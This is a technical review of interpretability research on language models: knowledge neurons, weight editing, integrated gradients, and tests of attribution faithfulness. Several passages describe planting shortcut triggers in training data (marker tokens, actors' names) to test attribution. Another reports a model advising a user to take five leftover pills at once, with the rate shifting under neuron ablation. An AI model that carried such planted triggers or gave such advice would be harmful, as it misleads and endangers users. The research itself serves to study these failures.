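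Exact patching did worse than integrated gradients. Arora and colleagues patched each head and MLP block separately and ranked them by the measured effects. Patching counterfactual values into the original run gave an average CPR of about 1.15, compared with 1.30 for integrated gradients. Patching original values into the counterfactual run did about as well as a random order. A score that perfectly predicted the effect of patching each component alone would not top this benchmark, because components interact when many change at once. The correlation between scores and measured effects is the more relevant test for someone who plans to patch neurons one at a time.

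## What a high-scoring neuron shows about knowledge and function

A perfectly accurate score would measure the effect of changing one neuron on one prompt. Researchers often want to conclude more, for instance that a model needs the neuron for arithmetic, or that the neuron stores the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, but each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
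|---|---|
| The neuron affects this output | Changing the neuron on this prompt changes the target |
| The model needs the neuron for a task | Ablating it makes the model fail on new examples of the task, while ablating other neurons does not |
| The neuron stores a fact | Changing it changes the model's answer however one words the question, and leaves other facts alone |
| The neuron has one describable function | A description predicts, on new texts, when the neuron is active and what changing it does |

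A neuron that raises the logit of every capital city affects the answer "Dublin". It may be necessary for answering questions about capitals, but it stores nothing about Ireland.

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that small sets of MLP neurons express particular facts. They studied BERT, which fills in a masked word, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank. Let $\bar w$ be a neuron's actual value on prompt $x$, and let $P_x(v)$ be the probability of the correct answer when the neuron has the value $v$. The neuron's score is

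$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar w \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha \bar w)}{\partial w}\,d\alpha.$$

This is IG-activations with a starting value of zero, which Dai and colleagues approximated in 20 steps. If only that neuron's activation changes, the score equals the effect of setting that activation to zero, so by definition the score supports only the first claim in the table.

In practice, the software must have moved many neurons at once, so the scores may not match the effects of ablating neurons one at a time. Moving each of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons separately, in 20 steps on nine prompts, would require 6.6 million gradient evaluations, but the search took only 13.3 seconds per fact.

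High scores on one prompt could reflect its wording, so Dai and colleagues filtered the neurons across paraphrases:

1. On each paraphrase, keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score.
2. Keep those that appear in more than 70% of the paraphrases.
3. Raise or lower the 70% threshold in steps of five points until the facts in that relation have between two and five neurons on average.

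Step 3 keeps the number of neurons per fact small (4.13 on average), so that small number is not a finding. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared 0.09. When Dai and colleagues ranked neurons by activation alone, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92, so the gradient-based score selected more specific neurons.

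The filter would still pass a neuron that just promotes the word "Dublin", because paraphrases of one fact also share a subject and an answer. Some examples suggest that the neurons respond to more than the names of the subject and answer. The neurons for Ireland's capital were most active (6.36) on a text that called Dublin "the capital and largest city" of Ireland, but their activation was only 1.27 on a text that called it an iconic destination in Ireland.

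Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling them raised it by 31%. Making the same changes to neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect. These percentages are relative, so a 29% fall from 0.60 leaves 0.43, and the model may well still give the same answer.

Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts. They subtracted the embedding of the old answer from each neuron's output weights and added eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But this control is weak because many random neurons are nearly inactive on a given prompt, and a neuron with near-zero activation adds almost nothing to the residual stream, whatever its output weights are. Editing equally active neurons would have been a fairer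 comparison.

Erasing a whole relation gave cleaner results. For places of birth, Dai and colleagues zeroed the output weights of the 20 neurons that appeared most often. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns less probability to the correct words, rose by 107% for that relation and by 1% for others. For work locations, the increases were 141% and 10%. This is fairly good evidence that the neurons matter for a type of question, which is a weaker claim than saying they store individual facts.

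### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the search on a grammar task that required no factual knowledge. BERT had to choose "this", "that", "these" or "those" to agree with a noun. The search found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. It found the plural neuron for every word pair with "these" or "those" and for none of the singular pairs.

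Dai and colleagues designed their paraphrase filter partly to remove neurons that carry grammatical information. But the filter keeps such neurons when the prompts share grammatical features, so passing it is not evidence that a neuron holds a fact.

Niu and colleagues conclude that the plural neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, and that only part of its effect matches the rule of grammar. Zeroing the neuron also made "two", "several" and "various" less likely, although none of these words was in the search, which is consistent with a general rule for plurals. But it lowered the probability of "scattered" as well, which usually precedes a plural noun but can precede a singular one, as in "scattered rioting".

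Ablating the neurons had little effect on the model's choices. BERT preferred the correct word in every sentence before the ablation and in 94.8% afterwards, the largest fall in any of the agreement tests that Niu and colleagues highlight. They also cite an evaluation in which factual edits based on knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

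They also tested ROME, an editing method that rewrites MLP weights. ROME nearly always changes the answer to the prompt it targets. But after an edit that changed Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

The reversed question is a demanding test, because a model could store the link from Canada to Ottawa separately from the link back. In that case, the edit changed one link and missed the other. The toothache result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model stores facts, because an association that covers "toothache" but not "tooth pain" is tied more to a wording than to a fact. Niu and colleagues call what MLPs store "token expression patterns". Whether such patterns count as "knowledge" is partly a matter of definition,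 but anyone who plans to edit a model needs to know which wordings the edit will affect.

### Successful edits do not confirm a location

Many researchers edit neurons to check that they have found the right ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, object that a successful edit does not show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the edit had to be at that site, or whether another site would have worked better. For example, an edit in a late layer can replace the answer regardless of which earlier layer retrieved it. According to Niu and colleagues, Hase and colleagues found discrepancies between causal tracing, a form of activation patching, and the effects of ROME edits. Causal tracing does not use gradients, so the problem is not limited to attribution scores.

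Niu and colleagues reject Hase and colleagues' conclusion that a better understanding of a model's mechanisms may not help people change its behaviour. They blame the focus on MLPs and expect that studying whole circuits, including attention, will give better control.

Dai and colleagues had presented their experiments as a proof of concept and left precise editing to future work. They noted that changing a relation spread over more neurons would require changing more of them, and that they had not studied how the neurons interact. This reasonably explains the low success rates, since removing four neurons need not remove a fact that depends on forty. But accepting this explanation means giving up the most striking part of the idea, that a handful of neurons holds a fact. The evidence supports the more modest view that these neurons make BERT more likely to produce certain answers.

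### Legal reasoning neurons

Recent work still scores neurons, selects the top ones and changes them, but usually to study tasks instead of single facts. Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, looked for neurons behind legal reasoning in seven open-weight models. They used three legal benchmarks and four others covering mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. To save computation, they replaced the integral with gradient times activation, averaged over training examples. They then zeroed the top 0.5% of units (between 1,305 and 9,338, including units in attention) and tested the model on new examples.

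Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 64.5% to 0% on Chinese law and from 78.8% to 0% on physical common sense. A loss of reasoning alone can't explain drops this large. The common-sense questions have two options, so a model that had lost only its common sense would still guess right about half the time. A score of zero suggests that the model had stopped giving usable answers.

As their main control, Onami and colleagues zeroed an equal number of randomly chosen neurons. They report that this left performance almost unchanged, but their results include large exceptions. On Swiss law exams, random suppression raised Qwen3-8B's score from 14.2% to 43.6% and lowered Gemma 3 12B's from 39.8% to 7.4%. Repeating the control with several random sets of neurons for each model would show how much of this is chance.

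Testing each set of neurons on the other tasks gives better evidence. In both Qwen models, zeroing the neurons selected for one task ruined accuracy on nearly all the others. Onami and colleagues then spared the neurons that ranked in the top 0.5% for all seven tasks. In Qwen3-8B, these were only 316 of the 5,529 neurons, but sparing them meant that accuracy fell mainly on the task the neurons were selected for. The same held in the other models.

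So the remaining neurons are specific to something about each benchmark. That could be legal reasoning, but the benchmarks also differ in language, length and answer format. In five of the models, the three legal benchmarks shared relatively many neurons, and in three models, suppressing the neurons for one tended to lower accuracy on the other two. Onami and colleagues describe this tendency as weak.

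These results don't show that any single neuron is necessary. Zeroing the top 100 neurons had little effect, and accuracy fell clearly only as the number zeroed rose from about 100 to 1,000.

### "Good" and "bad" neurons

Li, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, changed far fewer neurons and addressed some of these problems through their choice of target. They used four-option multiple-choice questions, and their target was the probability of the correct option relative to the other three. A neuron that makes all four answer letters more likely therefore gets no credit. To discount lucky answers, they shuffled the options into three versions of each question and added up the integrated-gradients scores.

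Li and colleagues called the 100 neurons with the highest totals "good" and the 100 with the lowest "bad". They then changed 100 neurons in all, zeroing good ones and doubling bad ones to impair the model, or doing the reverse to improve it. In LLaMA 2 7B, the first change lowered accuracy by an average of 51.4% of its original value, and the second raised it by 16.7%. Changing random neurons or those with the highest activations had almost no effect.

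On three of the four tasks, the impaired model scored about 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Scores near chance are more consistent with a loss of ability than scores of zero would be. The effects are probably somewhat inflated, though, because Li and colleagues tried eleven mixes of good and bad neurons and reported the best result.

Much of the effect was not task-specific. Changing 100 neurons that appeared in the sets for more than one task lowered accuracy by 38.5% on average, about three-quarters of the full effect. Changing some task-specific neurons improved common-sense reasoning but made sentiment classification worse, so "good" and "bad" describe a neuron's effect on a particular task.

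### Neurons that score highly on everything

The neurons shared across tasks suggest a general problem with shortlists, which is that some neurons appear on them far more often than others. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured this on ten million prompts in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. At the last position of each prompt, they scored every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by the size of its gradient times activation and listed the top five in each layer. If all neurons were equally likely to make the list, each would appear on about 0.035% of prompts. Seventeen neurons, which they call "always on", appeared on more than 20%.

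Someone who scored neurons only on legal questions would probably find such neurons near the top and might take them for legal neurons. Scoring the neurons on a varied set of other prompts as well would expose the mistake.

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, built a comparison of this kind into a search for grammar neurons in Llama 3 8B. They counted how often each neuron scored highly before nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and dropped neurons whose counts just followed the frequencies of those word classes. A chi-squared test made the decision:

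$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{4}\frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i},$$

where $O_i$ is the observed count for class $i$ and $E_i$ the expected one. With equally common classes, counts of 25, 25, 25 and 25 give 0, while 70, 10, 10 and 10 give 108. At their threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty neurons with no real preference would still pass.

They then trained a classifier to predict the next word's class from the list of top-scoring neurons on new sentences. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scores are computed from a gradient that depends on the word the model is about to produce, so the classifier's input already contains information about the answer.

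Shilov and colleagues checked their scores against layer 18 neurons that another group had linked to addition by learning directions with a causal role in arithmetic. The top 40 neurons by average score included 17 of the 28 known neurons for plain addition (60.7%) and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays (93.3%). Forty random neurons would be expected to include fewer than one. The score takes little compute and found most of the known neurons, but more than half of each top 40 were other neurons. Some of those may be arithmetic neurons that the earlier method missed.

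### Groups that matter when no member does

Shilov and colleagues mainly aimed to find groups of neurons, which they call communities, that repeatedly score highly on the same prompts. They tested each community on new prompts by removing it and, separately, by removing the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except those that were always on.

One group has six neurons in six layers and promotes words that start with a vowel after "an". On prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons changed the prediction greatly, with a median Kullback–Leibler divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in those layers, largely preserved the prediction, with a divergence of 0.053.

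Yet no single member was necessary. In a closer test on 100 prompts, the divergence was 0.06 with all six present and at most 0.07 after removing any one of them, even the strongest. Ablating these neurons one at a time would have suggested that none mattered. In another group, which copies names from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A group's effect shows little about how much the model depends on each member.

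Using groups of at most 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts. In a smaller comparison, shuffling neurons between groups cut coverage from 9.9% to 2.9%, so it matters which neurons are grouped together. On most prompts, however, the groups did not account for any layer's contribution.

A language model classified 42.3% of the groups as completing common phrases such as "each other", and only 3.7% as retrieval and computation, which includes recalling facts. This fits Niu and colleagues' view that MLP neurons mostly handle patterns of wording. However, the search scored only the last position of each prompt, so it would miss neurons that retrieve a fact earlier, where the subject appears.

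### Describing what a neuron does

Researchers often describe a neuron by reading the texts that activate it most, focusing on the words just before the activation peaks. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether those nearby words are enough. They took 128 random MLP neurons from each layer of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and found the 20 passages that activated each one most strongly. They then scored how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, which is neuron attribution in Captum's terms.

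The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers. In later layers, more of the score went to tokens further back. These figures exclude the special token at the start of every text, which received most of the score in later layers, probably because it acts as an attention sink. Deleting distant words would be a useful check, because the distances are calculated from attribution scores. RelP freezes attention when it computes those scores, so it can miss a token that only directs attention.

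A neuron's effects can be distant too. In more than half of cases, the layer-0 neuron that contributed most to the correct next token was at an earlier position than the one where the model predicted that token. A description based on the tokens near a neuron's activation can therefore miss both its cause and its effect.

Arora and colleagues instead had language models describe groups of neurons from their full input and output scores. One test used a prompt that sometimes led the model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of replies. Zeroing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, as expected from its label. But zeroing the "medication safety deflection" group lowered it to 0%, and zeroing the "unsafe pill advice framing" group raised it to 56%. Both effects were the opposite of those expected from the labels.

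## Measuring whether token attributions are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if it makes sense to a human reader. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2020 that researchers should distinguish between the two. Suppose a classifier rates the review "a superb film" as positive, and an attribution gives "superb" the highest score. Most readers would find that convincing even if the model had not relied on the word. Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing the top-scoring words with words that human annotators marked as reasons for the answer.

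An attribution's agreement with human judgment can be unrelated to its faithfulness. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared the two on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which annotators marked the words that decide how the sentences relate. For GPT-2, DeepSeek 7B and Mistral 7B, overlap with the annotators' words had no detectable correlation with a faithfulness score (below 0.04 for each model). The samples of 351 to 493 examples were large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14, so a weaker link is possible. An attribution that highlights odd words may even be more useful, because it may have exposed a flaw in the model.

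### Removing words and keeping words

Most tests of faithfulness change the text and measure what happens to the output. ERASER, a benchmark that Jay DeYoung and colleagues released in 2020, made two such measures standard. Let $f$ be the model's probability for its original answer, $x$ the full text and $T$ the set of top-scoring tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus T), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(T).$$

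Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for "a superb film", 0.3 without "superb" and 0.8 for "superb" alone. Comprehensiveness is $0.9 - 0.3 = 0.6$, a large drop, so the prediction depended on the word. Sufficiency is $0.9 - 0.8 = 0.1$. A low sufficiency score is better because it means the word alone was nearly enough.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency give different results when words interact, as the two directions of patching do. If either "superb" or "wonderful" alone is enough to produce the prediction, each word has excellent sufficiency but zero comprehensiveness. In "not bad", the word "not" has high comprehensiveness but poor sufficiency.

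A deletion curve avoids choosing a fixed number of top tokens. The software removes tokens one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records the output after each removal. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.25 and 0.2 as the three words are removed, the average drop is 0.65. If the attribution had ranked "superb" last, the sequence might be 0.88, 0.8 and 0.2, with an average drop of 0.27. An insertion curve starts from an empty text and adds the highest-scoring tokens first.

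These measures depend only on the order of the scores. The infidelity measure in Captum also tests their size. If $s_i$ is the score of token $i$, and a random mask $m$ has $m_i = 1$ for each token that the test removes, then for text the measure amounts to

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_m\left[\Bigl(\sum_i m_i s_i - \bigl(f(x) - f(x_m)\bigr)\Bigr)^2\right],$$

where $x_m$ is the text after the removal. Suppose the scores are 0.6 for "superb", 0.08 for "film" and 0.02 for "a". They predict a drop of 0.6 when "superb" goes and 0.1 when the other two go, which is exactly what happens, so infidelity over these two removals is zero. Doubling every score leaves the deletion curve unchanged but raises infidelity to $(0.6^2 + 0.1^2)/2 = 0.185$.

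According to Captum, infidelity is derived from the completeness axiom. If the only removal tested replaces the whole input with the baseline, any attribution that satisfies completeness has zero infidelity. Removing single words or small groups of words is a harder test.

### Text unlike anything in the training data

The main objection to all these measures is that models rarely process texts with missing words. When the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, part of the fall may come from losing "superb" and part from the remaining text being unusual. A method could therefore score well by finding words whose removal makes a text ungrammatical.

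In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the top-scoring features from the training examples as well as the test examples, then training a new model on what is left. Because the new model is trained on inputs with these gaps, a fall in its accuracy means that the deleted features carried information. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that retraining tests gave the same ranking of methods as its other tests, with its own method first, but it omits the figures. Retraining also doesn't directly measure whether an attribution is faithful to the original model. If the original model relies only on "superb" and the new one learns to use "wonderful" instead, accuracy holds up even though the attribution was right about the original.

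Another remedy is to train the model to handle gaps. F-Fidelity, a 2025 method by Xu Zheng and colleagues, fine-tunes the model on perturbed inputs before testing it. Basu and Chakraborty object that the fine-tuned model is not the one people use, and that fine-tuning takes hours for each dataset. But their own results show why some remedy is necessary. On short film reviews, they compared the words that GPT-2's attention weights ranked highest with an equal number of random words. The attention-ranked words preserved the prediction better in 59.8% of comparisons when the test deleted all other words, but in only 12.9% when it replaced those words with an unknown-word token, which GPT-2 had never learned to treat as a gap.

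Madsen and colleagues turn the objection into a definition. They call an attribution faithful, for a stated set of interventions, if it meets two conditions. Agreement requires that the scores predict the effect of each intervention to within a chosen tolerance $\xi$:

$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta\ell$ is the actual change in the logit and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ the change that the scores imply. Validity requires that training prepared the model for the altered inputs. Agreement resembles infidelity, but it limits the worst error where infidelity averages them.

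An attribution can meet either condition without the other. Scores might perfectly predict how a model responds to meaningless input, which is agreement without validity. Steerling-8B, the masked-diffusion model of Madsen and colleagues, can have validity without agreement. Its training masks a random share of each block of text, anywhere from none to all, so masking one word or all but one is a valid intervention. But its integrated-gradients scores can still differ from the effects of masking.

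### Planting the answer

Researchers can avoid deletion altogether if they know in advance which words a model uses. Early evaluations lacked such a reference. Pepa Atanasova and colleagues, for example, judged explanations in 2020 by faithfulness measures, by the consistency of their rationales and by agreement with human annotations. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, complain that evaluations of that period used different stand-ins for the truth and ended up recommending different methods. Their own answer was to plant a rule in the training data:

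1. Invent marker tokens that do not occur in the dataset.
2. Copy some real examples, insert the markers at random positions, and set each label by the rule. These copies enlarge the dataset by 20%.
3. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
4. Check that the first model gets nearly everything right on new texts with markers, and that the second does no better than chance.
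5. See how high each attribution method ranks the markers.

The label followed one of three rules: a single marker decided it, a marker decided it only if a second special token was present, or the order of two markers decided it. Across three datasets and all three rules, BERT's accuracy on the marked texts averaged 99.91% and never fell below 99.7%, while models trained on the original data got 50%. The planted rule therefore explains BERT's predictions on these texts. Accuracy on ordinary texts barely changed.

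Bastings and colleagues then measured precision (the share of the top $k$ tokens that are markers, where $k$ is the number of markers) and mean rank (how far down the list you have to read to find all the markers). If an attribution ranks one of two markers first and the other fifth, its precision is 0.5 and its rank is 5.

"Will You Find These Shortcuts?" tested eight versions of integrated gradients, which differed in the target (logit or probability), the baseline (zero or a mask, unknown-word or padding token) and the number of steps (100 or 1,000). Such settings can greatly affect the results. Some popular configurations did poorly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. The rank of integrated gradients in this test is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings, the model and the kind of shortcut.

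Planted markers favour methods that are good at finding one or two decisive tokens. Real shortcuts are usually weaker. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, made a more realistic version with actors' names in film reviews. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 24,862 reviews, in about 0.3% of which one actor appeared only with positive labels or another only with negative ones. They then swapped these names into new reviews:

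| Review | Original actor | "Good" actor | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% correct | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% correct | 33.4% | 87.4% |

A misleading name cut accuracy by 33 points on average. When 1% of the training reviews contained a shortcut, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. Because the effect of the name is known and only partial, this design can test the size of the scores as well as their order. The name should score highly when swapping it changes the model's answer, and much lower when the rest of the review determines the answer.

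The team also found that a few late attention heads detected the name and pushed the model towards a label before it had processed the whole review. Patching in these heads and the first MLP layer reproduced 57% of the shortcut's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones.

### Randomising the model

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that takes less computation in 2018. An attribution is supposed to explain what a model has learned, so it should change substantially when random numbers replace the model's weights. It should also change when the model is trained on shuffled labels. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the best-known result is that guided backpropagation and deconvolution failed the test with random weights. Their pictures looked convincing partly because they mostly traced the input.

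Passing is necessary but far from sufficient. A program that returned fresh random numbers every time would pass both checks.

It is also difficult to tell whether an attribution has changed. For an image model, *Playing the network backward* (2026) follows the usual procedure of randomising more and more layers and comparing the attributions before and after. It leaves out a popular similarity measure because Alexander Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that such measures can stay misleadingly high. This happens because some of the input's structure and the scale of the activations survive the randomisation.

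Cosine similarity can make an attribution method appear to fail a weight-randomisation test even when its top-ranked inputs change almost completely. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) gives an example for images. With all weights randomised, integrated gradients changed more than any other method, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 to its original scores. The model's built-in explanation had a similarity of 0.963, but only 10.9% of its top-scoring patches stayed the same, close to the 10% expected by chance. The cosine was high because the scores were smooth and never negative, which makes any two sets of them look similar by this measure. Token scores combined with a norm are also never negative, so comparing rankings is safer for text too.

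### Controlling how many words survive

For language models that generate text, a common way to reduce the problem of deletion is to remove tokens at random, with probabilities that depend on their scores. Soft-NS (for sufficiency) and Soft-NC (for comprehensiveness) do this with scores between 0 and 1. Soft-NS keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets it to zero, while Soft-NC removes the embedding with that probability. Both then measure how far the next-token distribution moves, relative to how far it moves when the input is all zeros. Higher is better for both, unlike in ERASER.

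Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious bias in these measures. A method with generally high scores keeps more words, so the output stays closer to the original whether or not the right words score highest. Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average equals a fixed share $\pi$:

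$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

With scores of 0.81 and 0.09, for instance, the test keeps 45% of the words on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores become 0.9 and 0.3, so the test keeps 60% on average, and the ranking of the words does not change. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and report the area under the resulting curve.

The correction changes the ranking drastically. The table shows sufficiency for Llama 3.1 8B on long film reviews.

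| Method | Words kept on average, uncorrected | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 |
| Last-layer attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

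Random scores ranked second under the original measure, which is reason enough to distrust it, and last under the corrected one. Attention and Value Zeroing (which blanks each token's representation in turn) rose from the bottom two places to the top two.

Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, combines gradients with attention and had the best average comprehensiveness score on all three models they tested. However, they chose the number of layers it uses separately for each dataset and model, based on its results on these same measures, while they ran most of the other methods with default settings. On Llama 3.1 8B, Grad-ELLM's lead comes entirely from one of the five datasets, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Scores on BoolQ ranged from 1.6 to 2.4, while no score on the other four datasets exceeded 0.82. Averaged over those four, Value Zeroing (0.568) and attention (0.567) lead, and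 Grad-ELLM (0.550) is fourth.

Huang and Chan also repeated the tests with attention held at its original values, so that the model could not redirect attention to the remaining words. Grad-ELLM then fell from first to seventh for comprehensiveness on the 8B model. Both versions of the test are reasonable. Letting attention change shows what the model would do with the altered text, while fixing it shows what the words contributed through the original attention pattern.

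Most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words were kept. Huang and Chan suggest that the model may need the surrounding context to do the task, or that the methods may rank the top words incorrectly.

### Comparing with random words

A comprehensiveness of 0.6 is impressive only if removing an ordinary word does much less. Basu and Chakraborty therefore compare every explanation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. They keep the top 20% of tokens and calculate how much of the prediction survives:

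$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}.$$

The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so chance would give 50%. In the paper's example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive score of 0.78, the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone 0.72, and an empty text 0.50. Retention is $(0.72 - 0.50)/(0.78 - 0.50) = 0.79$, and the win rate is 92%. If the test replaces the removed words with words from other reviews instead of closing the gaps, the score falls to 0.61, retention to 0.39 and the win rate to 68%.

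Basu and Chakraborty applied both versions to seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, on two sentiment datasets, a news-topic dataset and e-SNLI. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and method had win rates below 50%. Fourteen of those 18 used gradients and four used attention, although each method was used in 28 combinations. In some short reviews, the gradient method highlighted "a" but none of the adjectives. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 combinations "anti-faithful", which is too strong for win rates such as 49.6%, but GPT-2's 29.5% on e-SNLI is clearly worse than chance.

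Whether removed words are deleted or replaced with filler can change which attribution method scores higher. For Llama 3.2 3B on e-SNLI, attention had a slightly higher win rate than the gradient with deletion, 86.4% against 83.7%. With filler, the gradient stayed at 83.4% but attention fell to 42.6%. On long reviews, attention's win rate for the same model rose from 71.3% with deletion to 91.8% with filler, perhaps because deleting 80% of a long review leaves little normal text. These are the extremes. Across the 28 combinations that used attention, the median change was about 3 points, and five combinations crossed the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence.

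The paper tested integrated gradients on BERT, but memory limits ruled it out for the models with 7 billion parameters or more. The paper describes the BERT results as strong, but its figures do not support this. Among four methods, integrated gradients came second on three datasets, third on one and last on long film reviews, where it retained 0.149 of the prediction, compared with 0.519 for the plain gradient. It did not significantly outperform random tokens on a single example in any of the five datasets.

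That last result is not as bad as it sounds. With the 100 random sets used for BERT, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. After the correction for testing 500 examples, no example can count as significant unless at least 50 do. A method could therefore beat every random set on 40 examples and still have a significance rate of zero.

### Removing what a word tells the model

Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid gaps by averaging over the words that could have stood in the same place. If $r$ is the response and $p$ the prompt, the score of the token at position $\mu$ is

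$$A_\mu = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{P(r \mid p \text{ with position } \mu \text{ unknown})}.$$

The denominator is the average probability of the response over every token in the vocabulary that could fill that position, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each token given the rest of the prompt. Suppose only two words fit, the actual one with probability 0.7 and an alternative with probability 0.3, and the response has probability 0.6 with the actual word and 0.1 with the alternative. The denominator is $0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.45$, and the score is $\log(0.6/0.45) = 0.29$.

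This score measures what a word adds to the rest of the prompt. If the context gave the actual word a 99% probability, the score would drop below 0.01, even though changing the word would cut the probability of the response from 0.6 to 0.1. The calculation also takes a lot of compute, because it runs through the whole vocabulary for every position.

They compared the score with five other methods on six models of 0.1 to 1.7 billion parameters, using infidelity, deletion curves, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In most cases it did better than the others or came close. The comparison used only seven prompts, with one response from each model under each way of generating text, so it cannot establish a general ranking. The deletion test also replaced words instead of removing them, which suits a score based on replacement. The five methods did not include integrated gradients, and the closest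 to it was GradientSHAP.

### Where integrated gradients ranks

Huang and Chan provide the broadest evidence on current language models. The table shows where integrated gradients ranks by average score among nine methods on the two smaller models and eight on the largest, counting random scores as a method.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected sufficiency | Joint 2nd | 6th | 3rd |
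| Corrected comprehensiveness | 5th | Joint 6th | 8th |
| Sufficiency, attention fixed | 5th | 5th | Not reported |
| Comprehensiveness, attention fixed | 6th | 9th | Not reported |
| Deletion curve | 7th | 7th | Not reported |
| Insertion curve | 6th | 5th | Not reported |

The lowest-ranked methods on comprehensiveness did worse than random scores, but many of the gaps are tiny. On corrected sufficiency with the 8B model, the top six methods are within 0.012 of one another. Huang and Chan used only 16 steps, which may have been too few. Even with 16 steps, integrated gradients took about ten times as long as gradient times input on both smaller models, and it did better on some tests and worse on others.

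Integrated gradients ranks differently in other tests. In the earlier removal tests by Liu and colleagues, it came first in one of twelve combinations of model and dataset. On HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, *DMDIntel* (2026) found that masking the method's top tokens reduced accuracy sharply, because it had singled out a few explicit terms. *DMDIntel* treats this narrow focus as a weakness, but a short list of decisive words is useful to someone looking for shortcuts the model has learned.

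No ranking of methods holds across these tests. Whether a method beats random scores also depends on the measure. On the two smaller models, every method averaged higher than random scores on corrected sufficiency, but several averaged lower on corrected comprehensiveness. Someone choosing a method for a model therefore has to test it on that model, using the kind of word removal that matters to the application. Basu and Chakraborty recommend using at least two ways of removing words, with random tokens as a control, and treating any disagreement between the results as real uncertainty about the explanation.

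## How stable attributions are

An attribution is stable if it changes little when the input, the settings, the data sample or the training seed changes in a way that should not matter. Unlike faithfulness tests, which compare an attribution with the model, stability tests compare attributions with one another.

An attribution method can be perfectly stable and still useless, for example if it gives every token a score of 1 whatever the prompt. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that a constant explanation like this gets the best possible result on their own stability measure.

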